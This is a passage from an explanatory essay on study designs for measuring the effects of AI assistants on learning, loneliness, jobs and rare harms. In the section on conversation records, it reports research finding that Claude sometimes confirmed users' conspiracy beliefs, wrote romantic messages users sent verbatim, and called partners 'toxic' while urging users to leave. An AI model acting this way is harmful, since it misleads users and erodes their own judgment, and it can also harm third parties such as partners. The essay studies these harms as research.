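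After the experiment began, 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the fourteen-day group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group less than $6. If the people who left the one-day group had become less lonely, those who stayed would be lonelier than the full group, and stopping would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results, but reweighting can only use what they knew about the people who left.

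Almost all the outcomes are self-reports from people who knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better for it. In a follow-up two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group (a difference of 0.43 SD). ChatGPT's records, which about half the original participants agreed to share, showed a difference of only 0.11 SD, which was not significant. The records are imprecise and leave out other assistants, so the reports may still be accurate. But people who overstate how much their habits have changed might also overstate how much their loneliness has decreased.

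### Why stopping is not starting in reverse

Giving up AI reverses the effect of taking it up only if people who stop return to the state they would have been in had they never started. Without that assumption, if giving up AI makes people less lonely by 0.10 SD, we can't conclude that taking it up made them lonelier by the same amount.

The programmer in the earlier example finds 90% of errors with her assistant but now only 65% alone, down from 80%. Taking the assistant away for a week would show that it adds 25 percentage points, although she has gained only 10 compared with never having had it. Her skilling effect, in Wang and Baiocchi's terms, is 65 − 80, or −15 points. In general:

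gain measured by taking the tool away = gain compared with never having had it − skilling effect

or, for the programmer, 25 = 10 − (−15). The more a tool erodes people's skills, the more useful it looks in a trial that takes it away. The same applies to METR's second trial if its developers had become worse at working unaided. One of them compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

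The estimate for loneliness could be too low or too high. Some users may have lost touch with friends over two years of asking ChatGPT instead, and two weeks is a short time to revive a friendship. They would still be lonelier after the break than if they had never started using AI, so AI would have increased their loneliness by more than 0.10 SD. But a two-week break may also prompt people to socialize unusually often. If that accounted for the whole 0.10 SD, using AI might not have increased loneliness at all.

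The lasting effect is also ambiguous. If AI use itself keeps people lonely, their loneliness should gradually return once they resume using it, but no return was detectable two weeks later. Participants may have formed better habits. They may instead have been pleased to have completed a challenge, since they also reported feeling more competent and autonomous at the follow-up, but not at the end of the two weeks without AI.

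Stopping reduced loneliness more among people who had older ChatGPT accounts, but how much they used it each day made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. If so, the effect of stopping depends on how long someone has been a user, and no single estimate of it can be reversed to give the effect of starting. But people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

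Some drawbacks of a long break from AI also don't appear during a short one. People can put off a difficult report for two weeks but not for two years, so the lack of an effect on working time does not show that they could give up AI permanently without working longer.

Zhao and colleagues argue that experiments like theirs will become more necessary as non-users disappear. They are right that a trial in which people start using AI can now recruit only those who have held out, whose results are a poor guide to everyone else's. A trial in which people stop using it can recruit typical users, or at least those who will stop for the money on offer, and its results can show such users what to expect from a break. But a school deciding whether to introduce assistants to children who have never used one needs to know the effects of starting, which may differ from the effects of stopping.

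### When the product changes during the trial

Companies often update assistants without telling researchers. An update may change the model, the safety filter or the hidden instructions. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had planned a cybersecurity experiment around a model that then began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

What the trial measures then depends on who gets the update and when. Suppose pupils use an AI tutor for 12 weeks. The original model adds 0.01 SD of learning a week, and after eight weeks the company replaces it for everyone with a model that adds 0.03. The trial will find an effect of

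8 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.20 SD

The lottery was fair, and 0.20 SD is a correct estimate of the effect of having access to a changing product during those particular weeks. It is not the effect of either model alone. Twelve weeks with the original would have produced an effect of 0.12 SD, and 12 weeks with the replacement 0.36 SD.

That may be close to what a school about to sign a contract wants to know, although next year's updates may be better or worse than this year's. But a company deciding which of the two models to release, or a regulator asking whether one of them is safe, needs to know the effect of a fixed version, which the trial cannot measure.

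The result is harder to interpret if the update reaches only some of the pupils. Suppose schools with newer tablets get the better model a month before the others, and their pupils learn more. This could be because of the better model or because those schools have more money. The average for all pupils with the tutor also reflects an accidental mixture of versions that no school will buy. Paskov and colleagues count this as a threat to internal validity, because pupils in the treatment group are no longer all using the same version of the tutor.

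Updates also make it harder to study how people adapt. Wang and Baiocchi's definitions assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout. If doctors become less accurate in the third month of a trial, they may have grown complacent, or an update may have made the algorithm's advice worse.

The comparison group's tools also change. If a search engine starts putting AI-written answers above its results halfway through a trial, everyone in a comparison group limited to search now has a simple AI assistant, without breaking any rule. The tutor's measured effect may then shrink in the second half of the trial, even though the tutor is as good as before.

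## Which effects does a comparison of users with non-users miss?

In Zhao and colleagues' example, someone asks an assistant for a recipe instead of asking a relative. The relative also loses a conversation, even if she has never used AI. This is a spillover, an effect of one person's use on someone else. A trial that measures only the users' loneliness misses the effect on the relative. If she is in the comparison group, her added loneliness raises that group's average, and AI looks less harmful than it is.

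Most trials assume that one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the treatment. Statisticians call this "no interference", part of the stable unit treatment value assumption. In the invented class of ten students, each student had two possible exam scores, one with the assistant and one without. If the teacher graded on a curve, each student's mark would also depend on which classmates had the assistant. There are 1,024 ways to decide which of the ten students get it, so each student could have up to 1,024 possible marks, and "the effect of the assistant" would no longer be a single number.

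### A gain for users that adds up to nothing

Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for 20 jobs, and those who use an assistant to write their cover letters are three times as likely to be hired as those who don't.

| Applicants with the assistant | Chance of a job with it | Chance of a job without it | Gap between the groups | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | – | 20 |
| 25 | 40% | 13% | 27 points | 20 |
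| 50 | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 20 |
| 75 | 24% | 8% | 16 points | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | – | – | 20 |

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and researchers give the assistant to a random 50 of them. If 30% of the users and 10% of the non-users get jobs, the researchers will find a gap of 20 percentage points. But everyone would have had a 20% chance without the assistant, so half of the gap is a gain for the users and the other half is an equal loss for the non-users, which makes the total gain zero.

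Each applicant still has good reason to use the assistant, because those without it do worse at every level of adoption. Once everyone has it, applicants do no better than they did before anyone had it, and they are worse off by whatever they pay for it.

Spillovers can also make a tool look worse than it is. If students who learn from an AI tutor explain the material to classmates who don't have the tutor, the comparison group improves, and the trial underestimates the benefit.

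### Jobseekers in France

Researchers can measure spillovers by varying the share of people in each place who get the treatment. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this with a French programme in which private agencies helped unemployed young graduates find work. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible jobseekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose which jobseekers in each area would receive the offer.

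The areas with no offers show what happens without the programme. These are the results after eight months for people who were out of work at the start, with approximate intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference in the share with a long-term job | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People offered help and others in the same areas | +2.5 points | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| People not offered help and people in areas without the programme | −2.1 points | −4.6 to 0.4 |
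| People offered help and people in areas without the programme | +0.3 points | −1.9 to 2.5 |

An ordinary trial would have included only the first comparison, and the programme would have looked like a success. The other two comparisons suggest that most of the difference arose because jobseekers who weren't offered the programme did worse. This displacement was strongest where jobs were scarce. In depressed areas during the recession, jobseekers who weren't offered the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than those in similar areas where it didn't run.

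Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants, 36 found a long-term job because of the programme, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 non-participants in the same areas missed out on one. They caution against concluding that the programme destroyed jobs, since a net effect of zero is well within the margin of error. By 12 months, the participants' gains had disappeared.

Low take-up also matters more when there are spillovers. J-PAL, a research network whose members ran the trial, points out that only 35% of those offered help enrolled. The rest faced stronger competition without getting any help. Dividing the effect of the offer by the take-up rate therefore does not give the full effect of use here, because the programme also affected people who did not enrol.

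### What two-stage randomization costs

Crépon and colleagues could not tell whether displacement grew with the share of people offered help, even with 235 areas and 11,806 people in the main analysis. One reason is that eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young jobseekers, so raising the share of graduates offered help from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young jobseekers offered help by less than 10 percentage points. The displacement also appeared mainly among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

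Two-stage trials need many people because only some of them help to measure the spillover. If researchers use the five shares equally often, out of every 1,000 participants, 200 live in areas without the programme and 300 live in areas with it but get no offer. The spillover is the difference in outcomes between these two groups. People in the same area also tend to have similar outcomes, which further increases the number of participants needed. If each area has 100 participants and differences between areas account for 2% of the variation in outcomes, a two-stage trial needs more than five times as many people to detect a spillover as an ordinary trial needs to detect a direct effect of the same size.

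Researchers can reduce this drawback by carefully choosing what share of people to treat in each area. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) finds that when spillovers exist, the best design is not necessarily to treat everyone in some areas and no one in others, or to treat the same share in every area. But to choose the best shares, researchers need to know something about the spillovers they are trying to measure.

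Researchers studying AI also struggle to find areas with separate labour markets. A French jobseeker mostly competes with others nearby, but a freelance programmer competes with people all over the world, so researchers cannot randomly assign programmers to separate markets.

### Cover letters on a freelance platform

Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for short-term jobs, is a real counterpart to the invented job market. In April 2023 it gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that writes a cover letter for a job with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch, using more than five million applications in two fields.

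Access to the tool made letters better tailored to the job and raised the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by 5.2%, although the second result does not hold up in all the researchers' checks. The correlation between a letter's tailoring and the chance of hearing back fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still tailored their own letters probably gained less from doing so. However, some of these workers may have used ChatGPT, since GPT-4 had come out a month earlier.

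Employers instead paid more attention to workers' reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the total number of people hired. Users may therefore have gained a little while the market as a whole did not, much as in the table above.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to estimate what would happen if employers could no longer learn anything about ability from letters. They built a model of the market before language models, in which better workers find it easier to write a good application, and then removed the applications' value as a signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%.

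These figures describe an extreme case, and Cui and colleagues saw no fall in wages in the months after the tool's launch. But the model shows that able workers could lose their advantage even if total hiring hardly changes. A comparison of users with non-users would miss this loss, since it would affect able workers whether or not they used AI.

### When everyone's work becomes more alike

Similarity is a property of a group, so researchers cannot measure it by scoring each person separately. Suppose ten writers without an assistant produce ten stories with different plots and an average rating of 6 out of 10. With an assistant, their stories average 7 but share only four plots. The change helps a magazine that needs one story but hurts a publisher who wants ten different ones.

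*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found this pattern in an experiment that gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable than stories written without AI, with the largest gains for less creative writers. But the stories were also more similar to one another. As with the job applications, each writer has a reason to use AI even if readers end up with less variety.

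Later studies found similar patterns. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT came up with ideas that were more alike than those of people working alone. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that among 52,000 chess players, AI feedback improved individual play but led players to choose similar openings. Most experiments compare a group with AI to a group without it, but *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) examines what happens as more people in a population adopt AI. Individual work improved and took less effort, but diversity fell as adoption rose.

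How much diversity falls is less certain, partly because it depends on the measure. Researchers often convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and use the cosine between embeddings to measure how similar the texts are. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that this measure responds first to the length of the texts. If an assistant makes everyone's texts longer, the texts may therefore seem more alike in content than they are.

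Work can also become more similar without becoming worse. Chess players may choose the same openings because those openings are better, and it does little harm if many people send similar emails to their landlords. The loss of variety is more serious where people benefit from one another's differences, as when scientists try several approaches to a problem because they don't know which will work.

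### Why labour-market studies disagree

Two well-known studies of AI and jobs seem to contradict each other. In one of them, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) compared Danish workers who adopted chatbots with similar workers who did not. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. According to a summary by the research institute RFBerlin, they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to government records up to December 2024. An earlier version, also from 2025, put the limit at 1% and reported that chatbots saved users 3% of their time on average.

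Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compared occupations instead, using American payroll records. They also found no widespread job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

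The results differ partly because the studies cover different people. Most Danish workers with a chatbot may keep their jobs and salaries while graduates struggle to get their first job. The American data also run 18 months longer, and the gap they show had grown from 15% a year earlier.

Suppose companies start using AI to translate documents and need fewer translators. Translators who use chatbots and translators who don't may lose the same amount of work, so comparing them would show no effect. Comparing translators with plumbers would show the loss, but the difference would also reflect anything else that affected the two occupations differently, such as higher interest rates.

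Comparing occupations can also count the same jobs twice. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have taken exposed jobs take unexposed ones instead. Exposed occupations now employ 90 and unexposed ones 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. Some of the 19% gap in the American data could have arisen this way, so it is not an estimate of how many jobs AI has destroyed.

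Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to know how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends also began before AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

Early-career jobs in exposed occupations declined in Denmark too, but according to RFBerlin's summary of the Danish study, firms that adopted AI were not driving the decline. This counts against the simplest explanation, that firms with chatbots stopped hiring juniors, but it does not rule out effects on a whole occupation, including firms that have not adopted AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature. The American gap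 has kept widening, but that alone does not show what caused it.

### Harms too rare for a trial

A trial can also miss a severe harm simply because it is rare. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant and none of them comes to serious harm. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among N people is (1 − p)^N. Researchers can rule out, at the 95% level, any risk that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives approximately

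highest plausible risk ≈ 3/N

For 1,000 participants this is 0.3%. Among a billion users, it would be three million people.

| Participants, none harmed | Highest plausible risk | People harmed among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2.7% | 27 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |

The rule applies only to people like the participants. If researchers exclude people with a history of mental illness, even a very large trial will not show how safe the assistant is for them.

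Researchers can't assume that the assistant caused every case in a trial, because most serious harms, such as psychotic episodes, also happen to people who don't use AI. They have to look for an increase in the rate. If one person in 1,000 has a psychotic episode each year without using AI, a trial would need about 47,000 people to reliably detect a doubling of the risk, and about 3.3 million to detect a 10% increase. Among a billion users, a 10% increase would mean 100,000 extra episodes a year.

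### What conversation records can show

AI companies can look for rare problems in far more conversations than any trial could collect. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07%. With about 800 million weekly users, those shares came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

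Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy, or wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word.

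Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of conversations about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, often acting on it. In 0.018%, they had done something that seemed to go against their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

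Classification errors could also make the rates too high. The model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but even a tiny error rate matters when events are rare. If the model wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the reported 0.076%.

Even a perfectly accurate count doesn't measure an effect, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the assistant. Suppose 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts confide in an assistant. The count is 1,000 whether the assistant prevents ten suicides, causes ten, or makes no difference. Without the assistant, some might have called a friend or a crisis line, and others might have told nobody. Similarly, someone who discusses a conspiracy theory with an assistant might otherwise have found people on a web forum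 to confirm it.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. But the people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal questions. The researchers do not attribute the increase to any particular model.

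The records also leave out everyone except the user. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. If the user leaves because of a mistaken judgment, the partner is harmed too, but the data don't include that harm.

Counts still help researchers decide what to study. They show that a trial of relationship advice would be better for studying this kind of harm than a trial of programming help, and they help researchers estimate how many participants it would need.

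### Are these harms speculative?

Sceptics can fairly reply that many of the feared effects on society are speculative. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 publications about the harms of generative AI to the information people rely on. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine used one-off laboratory experiments. Some of the effects that researchers have measured outside the laboratory have been small. For example, the eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed opinion.

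But most of these studies could not have detected a spillover or a rare harm, so they are weak evidence that none exists. Lai and colleagues say that researchers would need a baseline from before the change, a way to tell where people used AI, and an account of what else could have caused it. Authorities recorded losses from online scams before AI was common, so a baseline for scams already exists. For trust in science, researchers would need two baselines, one for how often journals rejected or retracted unreliable papers and one for how much the public trusted research.

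Hospitals can record when doctors use AI and compare patients' outcomes. Studying patients who ask a chatbot at home is much harder, because AI companies and health services would have to link their records, which raises serious privacy concerns. Denmark's linked surveys and employment records show that similar linking is possible for studies of work.

With linked records, a company could find out whether a change to its assistant affects a rare harm. Suppose it changes how the assistant responds to people in distress and gives the new version to a random half of 200 million users. If one user in 10,000 would normally need emergency psychiatric care within a year, each half would have about 10,000 cases, enough to detect a change of about 4%. If only 1% of users agreed to have their records linked, the company could reliably detect only changes of about 40% or more.

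## Which study designs can give usable answers?

Sims and colleagues, who showed how imprecise large education trials still are, propose that researchers use randomized trials mainly to test how something works, and rely more on quasi-experiments to decide whether schools should use a programme that is already widespread. Quasi-experiments estimate a causal effect without random assignment, for example by comparing schools that adopted a programme with similar schools that did not.

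A trial designed to study a mechanism can use a narrow test and whichever students are available. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one such trial, in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. On a test taken without AI, students who had used an AI assistant with a structured method of prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides, while students who had used the assistant without the method scored 0.09 higher. With about 32 students in each group, each figure could be off by half a standard deviation, but the gap between them is large enough to suggest that the way students prompt matters. A university couldn't use this result to estimate how much its own students would gain over a year.

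For that decision, the university needs to know how large the effect is in ordinary use. A quasi-experiment can include every school that has adopted a programme and use exam results the government already collects. It is therefore often faster, cheaper and more precise than a trial, but it risks selection bias.

### How large the bias is in schools

Researchers can measure this bias by repeating a randomized trial's analysis without its randomly chosen comparison group. Weidmann and Miratrix (2019), in *Lurking inferential monsters?*, did this for 14 programmes in English primary schools. They kept the schools that had received each programme, but compared them with schools from outside the trial that had similar records. Since the schools with the programme are the same in both analyses, their scores cancel out:

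estimated bias = average score of the trial's comparison schools − average score of the matched schools

Across 42 estimates, the average size of the bias was 0.03 SD, and none was larger than 0.11 SD. The errors were about as likely to make the programmes look better as to make them look worse. Sims and colleagues also cite a study of four programmes, which compared schools' trends over several years and had a typical bias of 0.01 SD. Both studies share authors with the proposal, but other researchers have found similar results. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, put the average bias of this kind of comparison between −0.01 and 0.042 SD.

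In the 141 large education trials, the typical chance error was about 0.08 SD, so a quasi-experiment with thousands of schools and a bias of 0.03 SD would usually be more accurate than one of those trials. But 0.03 SD is half the average effect those trials found, and adding more schools doesn't reduce the bias. A quasi-experiment can therefore identify a very good or very bad programme, but it cannot reliably tell a slightly useful one from a useless one.

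### When people choose for themselves

Sims and colleagues say in a footnote that their figures apply only when schools choose a programme, and that bias is considerably harder to remove when pupils choose. A school that buys an AI tutor for all its pupils resembles the cases they studied, unlike a student who opens ChatGPT at home.

In *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024) measured the bias that arises when people choose whether to take part in a programme. They used 44 randomized trials of development programmes in which some people took up what was available and others did not. For each trial, they compared the two groups, adjusted for everything the data recorded about them, and checked the resulting estimate against the trial's result. The average bias was close to zero, but it varied between programmes with a standard deviation of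 0.16, so researchers studying a new programme would not know whether their estimate was too high or too low.

They calculate that a randomized trial with 148 people who all follow their assignment is as accurate as a study of this kind with infinitely many people. This is consistent with the standard error formula used earlier, since 2/√148 is 0.16. If only a quarter of those offered the programme take it up, the trial needs about 2,400 people, which is still feasible.

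Adjusting for detailed user records doesn't necessarily remove bias. *Close Enough?* (2022) compared 663 advertising experiments at Facebook with estimates that adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics of each user. For the outcomes closest to a purchase, the median advert produced an increase of 5% according to the experiments and 24% according to the better of two statistical methods. An AI company that compares heavy and light users would face a similar problem, however much it knows about them. The bias may differ, though, because Facebook's software chose who saw the adverts, whereas people mostly choose for themselves how much to use AI.

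Earlier measurements of the same outcome reduce bias more than a long list of other characteristics does. Schools have such measurements, and England's National Pupil Database, for example, contains test scores from several ages. Weidmann and Miratrix report that when researchers reanalyzed Project STAR, the Tennessee class-size experiment, they had no earlier scores and the bias averaged 0.17 SD. No comparable records exist for most effects of AI assistants, such as effects on friendships or unaided writing. The development studies also used data from a single point in time, so their estimates of bias may be too high for studies that follow people before and after they start using AI.

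The proposal therefore applies only partly to AI. It suits AI tutors and other tools that whole schools, hospitals or companies adopt, if someone has been recording the outcome for years. Some form of random assignment is much harder to replace when studying assistants that individuals choose to use.

### Staggered rollouts

Organisations often introduce a tool in stages, so for a while researchers can compare groups that have it with groups that don't yet. In this invented example, a school district gives an AI tutor to three groups of schools in turn. The table shows each group's average maths score at the end of each year. Bold figures are for schools that have the tutor.

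| Schools | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60 | **65** | **69** |
| Second group | 54 | 57 | **62** |
| Third group | 50 | 53 | 56 |

In year 2, the first group scores 10 points higher than the average of the other two, but it was already 8 points ahead. Its own scores have risen by 5 points, but scores are rising everywhere. A difference-in-differences calculation removes both problems by subtracting the change in the schools still waiting:

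effect = (65 − 60) − (55 − 52) = 2 points

Here 52 and 55 are the averages of the second and third groups in years 1 and 2. The calculation assumes that, without the tutor, all the schools would have improved equally. If the district had started with schools whose scores were already rising by 5 points a year, the tutor would have had no effect, and the calculation would still give 2. Researchers should therefore check scores from several earlier years. *The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, which tested such designs against three randomized trials, found no bias where the difference in earlier trends was clear and easy to model.

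Schools that already have the tutor make a poor comparison group. In year 3, the second group gains 5 points and the third gains 3, which again gives an effect of 2. But the first group gains 4, because its pupils are still getting better at using the tutor. A researcher who used the first group for comparison would find an effect of only 1 point. If the tutor's effect had grown faster, the same calculation could make a helpful tutor look harmful.

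The district could remove most of the uncertainty by randomly choosing the order in which groups get the tutor. This would make the rollout a randomized trial at almost no extra cost. The trial would still end when the last group got the tutor, so it could measure effects over two years but not over ten.

ChatGPT became available to everyone at once in November 2022, rather than to a randomly chosen group. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a method similar to Chirikov's to study 138,386 students at the University of Michigan. It compared courses that rely on homework and essays with courses that rely on supervised exams, before and after the release. But the pandemic had moved teaching online and probably made grading more lenient, and courses returned to normal at different speeds. ChatGPT had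 no detectable effect on grades if these pandemic effects had disappeared by the time it was released, but it raised grades slightly if they persisted.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues can rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale, which is a useful result. They could not determine whether there was any rise at all, and more students would not have helped, because the uncertainty is about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Their method compares courses, so it also misses any effect that all courses share, such as students learning less in every course.

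### Random encouragement

Researchers who cannot decide who uses an assistant can still randomly choose whom to encourage to use it. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Before their appointments, a random half of the participating doctors' patients received access to a chatbot that discussed their symptoms. Only 17% of those given access used it. The researchers then linked the chatbot's records to the hospital's.

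Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, compared with 87% of patients without it. Dividing by the 17% who used it gives the effect of use:

4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points

Diagnostic testing rose by 2.7 points among patients offered the chatbot and by 16 points among those who used it. This rise and the fall in prescriptions both match the chatbot's advice, since it usually warned about medicines but recommended tests freely. The hospital's records let the researchers follow patients for months afterwards, and they found that the effect on prescriptions faded while some of the increase in testing remained. Chen and colleagues do not claim that patients were better or worse off, because some of the prescriptions that patients didn't receive may have been necessary.

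To arrive at the figure of 27 points, researchers must assume that the offer changed outcomes only through use of the chatbot. If the offer alone had prompted patients to question their doctors, and this had reduced prescriptions by 1 point, it would have added about 6 points to the estimated effect of use. Researchers must also assume that the offer didn't put anyone off using the chatbot. As in trials with contamination, the result describes only people whose use depended on the lottery.

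Trials also need to be very large when encouragement raises use only slightly. The number of people needed equals the number for a trial in which everyone follows their assignment, divided by the square of the difference in use between the groups. In Gallegos's trial in Chile, emails raised use by 11 percentage points. With that difference, detecting a 0.20 SD effect of use would take about 65,000 students instead of 780. Encouragement works best when the offer makes a large difference to use, or when a company can send it to millions of people.

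### Comparing versions

If nobody will go without AI, researchers can give everyone an assistant and vary which one. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a trial in which students wrote essays with one of two chatbots. One led them through structured questions about their argument, and the other was a simpler tutor. Neither was allowed to write the essay. The students did not know the researchers were comparing two approaches, so their expectations of AI should have been similar in both groups.

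These trials suit companies, which can randomly assign versions to very large numbers of users. But they cannot show whether either version is better than no assistant. In the Turkish maths trial, students with the guided tutor scored 0.18 SD higher on the exam than those with ordinary GPT-4, but a third group, which had only textbooks, did just as well as the guided-tutor group. A company that had compared only the two AI products could have advertised a substantial gain in learning.

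Researchers can also keep the product the same and vary how people learn to use it. In a trial reported in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), students in a programming course received one of four kinds of instruction in using AI. About six weeks later, they answered test questions in a supervised paper exam. This design measures how the instruction affects what students can do alone, without keeping anyone away from AI.

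### Cohorts and standing trials

None of these designs easily covers the years over which skills, habits and friendships change. A cohort study follows the same people for a long time, with or without random assignment. It can show when changes happen, in whom, and which changes are worth testing in a trial. But without random assignment, it cannot fully separate cause from consequence. Cohort studies also lose participants over time. If 10% leave each year, only 59% remain after five years.

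A cohort becomes much more useful if researchers make offers to randomly chosen members, such as a better assistant, lessons in using one, or payment for going a month without one. They can then use the cohort's regular surveys and tests to measure the effects of each offer, without recruiting new participants every time.

One expert told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a study didn't test some other model, treating it like a test of the model alone. Rerunning the study would require new participants. A standing trial would avoid starting from scratch by recruiting continuously and replacing the assistant as new models appear. Platform trials in medicine similarly add and drop treatments under a single set of rules. The idea is still largely untried for AI assistants.

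A standing trial could also separate improvements in AI from changes in its users. Suppose the trial randomly assigns new participants each month to the current assistant, an old version that never changes, or no assistant. At first, both assistants raise scores by 0.10 SD. Two years later, the old version raises them by 0.15 SD and the current one by 0.25 SD. Because the old version hasn't changed, its extra 0.05 SD must come from something else, such as people's growing skill with AI. The 0.10 SD difference between the two assistants comes from newer models.

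With 200 new people a month in each group, the trial would be too imprecise to reliably detect a difference between two groups smaller than 0.28 SD in a single month, or 0.08 SD over a year. The current assistant might change several times during that year, and the yearly figure would then be an average over all its versions. The trial would also need a company to keep an old model available for years, and enough people willing to go without an assistant.

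### What depends on the companies

The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed several remedies that researchers could adopt on their own. Research groups could build a shared library of tasks so that each team doesn't need to invent and test its own. They could agree on standard comparison groups for common settings, and always say which technology the assistant replaces. They could train participants to use AI before a trial, or measure their skill and balance it between the groups. To limit contamination, they could lend participants restricted laptops or hold an "amnesty" at the end, when people can admit to using AI without losing their payment.

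Studies that need a fixed model version depend much more on the developers. The experts want developers to label every version and keep it available for the length of a study, if necessary only inside a secure research environment. Researchers can avoid this dependence by using a model whose weights they can download and keep, but their results may not apply to the products most people use.

Staged releases also depend on companies. One expert pointed out that companies often cannot give a new product to everyone at once anyway, so working with academics to vary who gets it first would be little extra burden. An unwelcome result may be a bigger concern for a company. The company also controls the records of who used the product and may control what researchers can publish. The same expert noted that a contract can secure the right to publish, though this is easier for researchers who don't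 depend on the company for access. Only one of the experts interviewed was from an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about which of these terms companies would accept.

### A stricter standard for trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, sets out 33 guidelines, including that researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, measure people's skill with AI before assigning them to groups, keep the model version fixed, track who actually uses AI, and report harms such as loss of skill. Each conclusion should specify the people, the task, the comparison, the period, and the size of the effect with its uncertainty interval.

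The most demanding guideline lowers the usual significance threshold from p < 0.05 to p < 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. A trial of an assistant that has no effect would then report an effect by chance once in 200 times instead of once in 20. If researchers ran 1,000 trials of different assistants, only 100 of which had any effect, and each trial had 80% power, the usual threshold would on average produce 80 real effects and 45 false ones. The stricter threshold would reduce the false ones to four or five, and the trials would still detect 80 real effects if they were large enough to keep the same power.

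Meeting the stricter threshold would take about 70% more people per trial. Judging by their confidence intervals, several prominent results would miss it, including the gains from Google's tutor in Sierra Leone and from the guidance emails in Chile, and the harm from ordinary GPT-4 in Turkey. These findings may well be true, but under the guidelines they would count as suggestive until someone replicates them. A less strict threshold may apply to direct replications and to preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

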